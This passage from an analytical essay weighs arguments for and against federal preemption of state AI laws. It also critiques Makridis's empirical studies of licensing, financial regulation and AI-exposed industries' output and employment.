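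Preemption can come with federal rules. Laye would require developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, much as California already does, and would leave most other uses to existing agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, accepted that preemption could "in principle" give companies consistent rules and spare small firms high compliance costs.

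### What critics of preemption answer

A ban on state laws saves companies money immediately, but it protects the public only if Congress replaces those laws. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the 2025 moratorium would have removed nearly all state laws aimed at AI and replaced them "with nothing". Senator Marsha Blackburn similarly said that federal laws on children's online safety and privacy had to come first, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. This objection is persuasive against a moratorium alone, but much weaker against a law that also sets national duties.

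A federal law could also replace many clear state rules with a single unclear one. Just Security criticises the White House proposal for using terms such as "undue burden" that have no established meaning in preemption law. If Colorado required a yearly bias test for the loan tool, the supplier would have to wait for a court to decide whether the test was an undue burden, and might have to prepare for both outcomes.

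Critics also value states as places to try policies. RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) grants that state rules impose costs on businesses, but argues that Congress can learn which ones work. The Institute for Family Studies treats the state AI laws of 2023 to 2025 as a starting point for federal legislation. Colorado's experience can also support this view. Its legislature passed an ambitious law, ran into problems and narrowed it, and the other states could watch before copying it.

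Researchers learn less from such experiments if national companies apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, because they then have no unregulated state for comparison. But preemption would remove the comparison altogether. This should matter to Makridis, who has called for research into whether regulations work and who often compares states in his own studies. In his column on occupational licences, he asks state legislatures to recognise one another's licences and doesn't ask Congress to override them.

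Workers and consumers could also lose protections. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen wrote in Gulf Today (2026) that state regulation is "the only meaningful safeguard" against a growing set of AI harms. That overstates the case, since federal civil rights and lending laws still apply to decisions made with AI. But some state laws, such as Connecticut's rule for job applicants, make hidden uses of AI easier to notice.

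Branch also says there is "no serious evidence" that state rules harm innovation, and points to booming investment and record company valuations. These figures are evidence against the claim that state laws are crushing the industry. But they show little about the effect on small firms, since the largest companies account for much of the boom and can most easily afford to comply. They also don't show how much investment there would have been without the laws. A January 2026 op-ed in Fortune argues that conflicting state rules waste startups' engineering talent and help Chinese competitors, who work under a single national framework.

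The case for preempting differing state laws depends on how they differ. A developer can meet both California's 15-day reporting deadline and New York's 72-hour one by reporting within 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline is a burden, but California's longer deadline adds little to it.

Fairness rules could cause a more serious conflict. The hypothetical loan tool described earlier approves people who would repay at the same rate in groups A and B, but its approval rates for all applicants differ between the groups. Suppose one state required the first kind of equality and another required the second. To satisfy both without changing its decisions for group A, the lender would have to approve 21 more people in group B, all of whom would default. It would probably use two versions of the tool instead. No state is known to have set such specific requirements, but if states did so, the case for a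 federal standard would be much stronger.

No known critic of light-touch AI regulation names Makridis, and these objections are to positions he hasn't publicly taken. If he applied his stablecoin argument to AI, the objection about a regulatory gap would be weak, because he wanted federal duties in place alongside state supervision. The strength of the objection about experiments would depend on whether states could demand more than the federal minimum. He doesn't address that question in his stablecoin column and hasn't answered it for AI.

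## What his studies of regulation and AI measure

Makridis's statistical studies cover rules for workers and banks, and the growth of industries whose tasks suit AI. None compares places or companies with and without an AI law, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI regulation.

### Occupational licences and a count of words

In their newspaper column on Californian licensing, Makridis and the economist Patrick McLaughlin write that a 10% rise in restrictions "caused" a 2% increase in hourly wages and a 4% drop in employment. The research began as a working paper, *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* (Makridis and McLaughlin, 2024), which measured licensing rules in state regulations between 2017 and 2022. They trained a model to recognise licensing rules, using more than 600 documents they had labelled by hand, and then counted every "shall", "must", "may not",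 "required" and "prohibited". A second model matched each text to a broad group of occupations, such as construction and extraction.

Makridis and McLaughlin's example is an Idaho rule on plumbing apprentices, which contains six of the words they count. One "shall" makes apprentices pay a registration fee. The only "must" makes them work under supervision for four years. The word "required" appears in a sentence that says registration needs no examination, so the method counts the absence of a requirement as a restriction. They admit that the count is imperfect but expect such errors to offset each other.

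That may be true of stray words, but the count still gives every requirement the same weight. A fee and a four-year apprenticeship each add one to the total. In a law on the loan-screening tool, "the supplier must test for bias" would count as much as "the supplier must keep its address up to date". The count also leaves out any benefit to customers, and it agrees only partly with an established index of state licensing, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.45.

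The main estimate comes from an equation of this form:

log(employment) = γ × log(restrictions) + state effect + year effect

Here γ is the percentage change in employment that goes with a 1% rise in restrictions. The estimate is −0.044, so 10% more restrictions go with 0.44% fewer jobs. The paper's results section gives that figure, but its abstract gives 4.4%, ten times as much. The abstract overstates the wage effect in the same way. Makridis repeats the larger figures in *License to Work*, a co-written article for City Journal.

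The difference is easy to see with 1,000 workers who earn $20 an hour, in a state that adds 10% more restrictions.

| Source of the estimate | Wages | Jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper column | +2% | −4% | 960 workers at $20.40 |
| Working paper, abstract | +3.3% | −4.4% | 956 workers at $20.66 |
| Working paper, results | +0.33% | −0.44% | About 996 workers at $20.07 |

The column relies on a journal version that Makridis and McLaughlin published under a different title in 2025. That version's estimates may differ from the working paper's, but a 4% loss is hard to reconcile with their finding that restrictions nearly tripled after 2019. If each 10% increase cut employment by 4%, a tripling would eliminate more than a third of the jobs. The smaller estimate implies a loss of about 5%, which is much more believable.

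"Caused" is also too strong, because the authors couldn't adjust for permanent differences between occupations. Restrictions varied too little within each occupation over time, so they mostly compare different occupations in the same state. There are fewer surgeons than shop assistants, for example, and surgeons earn more, but licensing is only one of the reasons. Before the authors adjusted for state and year, having more restrictions was associated with higher employment. They acknowledge that differences they couldn't observe may bias the results.

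Makridis and McLaughlin accept that there is a strong case for certifying brain surgeons and structural engineers. A word count can't identify these exceptions, because they depend on a judgement about the harm an incompetent person could do. They want legislatures to review licences regularly and keep rules clearly linked to safety or competence. A bias test for lending tools could meet that standard.

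### Regulation and automation in finance

Regulation can also change which workers a company wants. In *Rise of the “Quants” in Financial Services*, Makridis and Rossi (2020) compared a similar word count of federal rules with employment in finance from 2005 to 2017. They asked whether science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) jobs grew faster than other jobs in the same part of finance after it became subject to more rules.

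They found that a 10% increase in restrictions was associated with a 5.3% increase in STEM employment two years later, relative to other jobs. Employment of compliance officers rose by about 8.7%. Occupations with more routine work did worse as restrictions increased. They attribute this to banks automating tasks to save on compliance staff and avoid human errors that could lead to fines.

Makridis and Rossi found that the growth in STEM jobs wasn't explained by changes in technology or the cost of capital, or by business schools relabelling their finance degrees as STEM degrees. They also found no significant link between one year's hiring and the next year's rules, which makes it less likely that both were following an earlier trend.

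Their other check used the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis. Between 2002 and 2017, restrictions grew by about 66% in finance but only 15% in professional services, which also employ many STEM workers. The link between regulation and STEM hiring was clearly stronger in finance. The patent evidence is weaker. After the act, the four largest banks increased their patent applications by about 31% relative to other large banks, but this result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for correlation in each bank's applications from year to year.

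This study is more convincing than the licensing one because it follows the same occupations within the same industries over time. But it still treats every restriction alike, and it can't show which rule led a bank to hire a particular engineer. The 5.3% figure compares kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show whether regulation raised or lowered total employment in finance.

The result complicates the claim that regulation stifles innovation, as did the research on patents after Europe's privacy law. But the same mechanism might not apply to AI rules. Makridis and Rossi note that conventional regulation has typically not covered automation. If a law makes human loan officers document every decision, a lender has a reason to buy the loan tool. If the law also makes the lender audit the tool, automation saves less. An AI law could therefore slow the automation that earlier financial rules encouraged.

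### Growth in industries exposed to AI

Makridis's research with the economist Andrew Johnston is about AI itself. In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) used records covering nearly all US employers to follow industries in each state from 2017 to 2024. They gave each industry in each state an AI exposure score, based on its pre-pandemic mix of occupations and on how many tasks in those occupations AI could perform or assist. An industry with many programmers scores higher than one with many plumbers.

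The same industry can have different exposure scores in different states, as the oil industry in Texas employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from the one in Oklahoma. The authors tested whether more exposed industries grew faster, after removing changes that affected a whole state or a whole industry nationwide. They report results per standard deviation of exposure, which Makridis compares to the gap between a paramedic and a public relations manager in *Industries most exposed to AI are not only seeing productivity gains*.

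By 2024, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 10% more output, 3.9% more jobs and a 4.8% larger wage bill (the total that employers pay in wages). The working paper's abstract puts the output gain at 7%. Most of the growth in the wage bill came from extra workers, because average pay rose by only about 0.9%, close to the 1.0% to 1.1% that the authors found in separate data on hourly wages.

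Employment rose by about 4% where AI needs a person to work with it. Where AI can do tasks on its own, employment did not change significantly, and total wages fell slightly.

Makridis and Johnston calculate that workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. If an industry produces $100 million and pays $60 million of it in wages, a 10% rise in output adds $10 million, and a 4.8% rise in the wage bill adds $2.9 million. They say the other 71 cents goes to capital as profits, though some of that money has to cover taxes and worn-out equipment.

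On these figures, labour's share of output falls from 60% to about 57%, or roughly three percentage points. Makridis and Johnston describe the drop as five points. They seem to have treated a 5% fall in the share as a fall of five points.

The timing raises a larger doubt, because output and employment began to rise in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The authors attribute this early rise to business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. But in Makridis's own survey data from Gallup, only 9% of workers used AI often in 2023, and use was probably lower in 2021. It is hard to see how AI could have had such a large effect that early.

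Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists other possible causes of differences between exposed and unexposed occupations, including over-hiring during the pandemic and suitability for remote work. Johnston and Makridis's method removes any effect that was the same for an industry in every state. It wouldn't remove the effect of remote work if remote work helped oil companies in Texas more than those in other states because the Texas companies employed more programmers.

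Exposure scores are also predictions about what AI can do, and Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that nobody can yet confirm whether they are correct. Makridis and researchers at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US economic statistics, have partly addressed this by studying actual AI use instead of guessing which jobs use it. Each additional percentage point in the share of workers who used AI frequently was associated with 0.1% to 0.2% more output and 0.2% to 0.4% more employment. Growing companies may be quicker to adopt AI, which could explain the association.

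### What would test an AI law

The licensing paper compares occupations with more and fewer rules for workers, and the finance paper compares jobs under general financial regulation. Johnston and Makridis compare industries with more and less exposure to AI, using data that end before the state laws on the largest AI models took effect. Their results show what a law might put at risk if it slowed the use of AI, but not whether any law would slow it. None of these studies directly tests an AI law by comparing similar states with and without it, as in the earlier example of yearly audits for lending tools.

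An experiment by other researchers comes closer. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, surveyed more than a thousand US managers about their plans for AI. Before asking about those plans, they randomly assigned the managers to groups. One group read about a general AI law modelled on the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act. Another read about rules from the agency that oversees their industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care. Other groups read about existing law or a Californian privacy law, and a control group read about no regulation.

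Managers who read about the general law were willing to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes. Agency-specific rules had a smaller effect, and they also made managers attach more importance to bias and transparency, which would matter for a lending tool. This is some of the most direct evidence for sector-specific regulation, because it suggests that such rules could make companies more careful while discouraging AI use less than a general law would.

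The comparison is somewhat biased against general laws, because the rules differed in strictness as well as scope. Managers in transport, for example, read about a road safety agency that wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles. A strict agency might have discouraged them as much as the general law did.

Taken together, the regulatory information had its largest effect on firms with revenue below $10 million. But the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered only companies with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal data on more than a million consumers, so many of these small firms would have been exempt. Part of their reaction may have been a general fear of regulation.

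The experiment also measured managers' intentions just after they read about a rule. A company that later hired a lawyer and learned what the rule required might decide differently. The survey dates from 2019, before generative AI became common in offices, so its 16% figure is a poor forecast of how companies would respond today.

Managers also planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training employees to use AI. They planned more patents in health care and fewer in retail. These results suggest that a single figure for the effect of "AI regulation" on innovation would be misleading even if researchers measured real behaviour.

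### Whether the effects on workers justify intervention

Makridis and Johnston's results could support more regulation as easily as less. If most of the gains go to company owners, voters may reasonably want the government to intervene. Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work* (2026) argues that workers might not share in AI's gains "without deliberate policy interventions".

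Employment among young workers is another reason for concern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many employers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work, and they remained when technology companies were excluded. Payroll data through June 2026 still show a gap between young workers in exposed jobs and others, though overall employment remains strong.

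The 16% is a relative figure. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) puts the actual fall for this age group in the most exposed jobs at about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025. It contrasts this with the gains Johnston and Makridis found, particularly among young and highly educated workers.

Both findings can be true. If an industry with 50 young programmers and 950 other workers cuts the programmers to 42 and expands the other jobs to 997, employment of young programmers falls by 16% while total employment rises by 3.9%. Makridis and Johnston themselves argue that new firms and new kinds of jobs can outweigh losses in particular occupations. They also find larger wage gains for workers aged 22 to 30 than for older ones, but average wages only cover people who have a job, so they leave out graduates whom nobody hires.

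Autor and Kausik (2026) show mathematically in *Resolving the automation paradox* that automation can raise wages while reducing labour's share, because workers receive a smaller part of a larger total. In the example above, the wage bill grew from $60 million to $62.9 million even as labour's share fell. But the proof assumes a competitive economy, so it is less reassuring if companies are keeping extra profits that competition has not yet eroded, as Makridis and Johnston suggest they may be.

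Makridis and Johnston favour helping workers move over limiting the use of AI, which they argue would give up the productivity gains altogether. They criticise occupational licences, benefits tied to one place, and rules that make it slower to start a company. In their data, the employment gains were concentrated in states where workers changed jobs often before AI arrived, and were close to zero in states with low turnover. Makridis and McLaughlin cite research in which people who faced state-specific licensing exams were 36% less likely to move between states than their peers.

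This is a reasonable case for labour policy, though the evidence doesn't test any particular reform. States with high turnover may differ in many other ways, such as having younger workers or faster-growing cities. Easier movement between jobs also does little for a graduate who can't get a first one. The argument mainly answers people who would restrict AI to protect jobs. It has little bearing on a bias audit for the loan tool, which would protect applicants rather than the lender's staff.

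Makridis also considers labour policies that would be stricter on some employers. In a March 2025 column on pay and benefits, he suggests no longer tying basic benefits to a single employer, partly because generative AI has probably increased self-employment. He raises the possibility of tax credits for small businesses that provide benefits to low-paid staff, and of "penalties for large companies that leave most workers uncovered".
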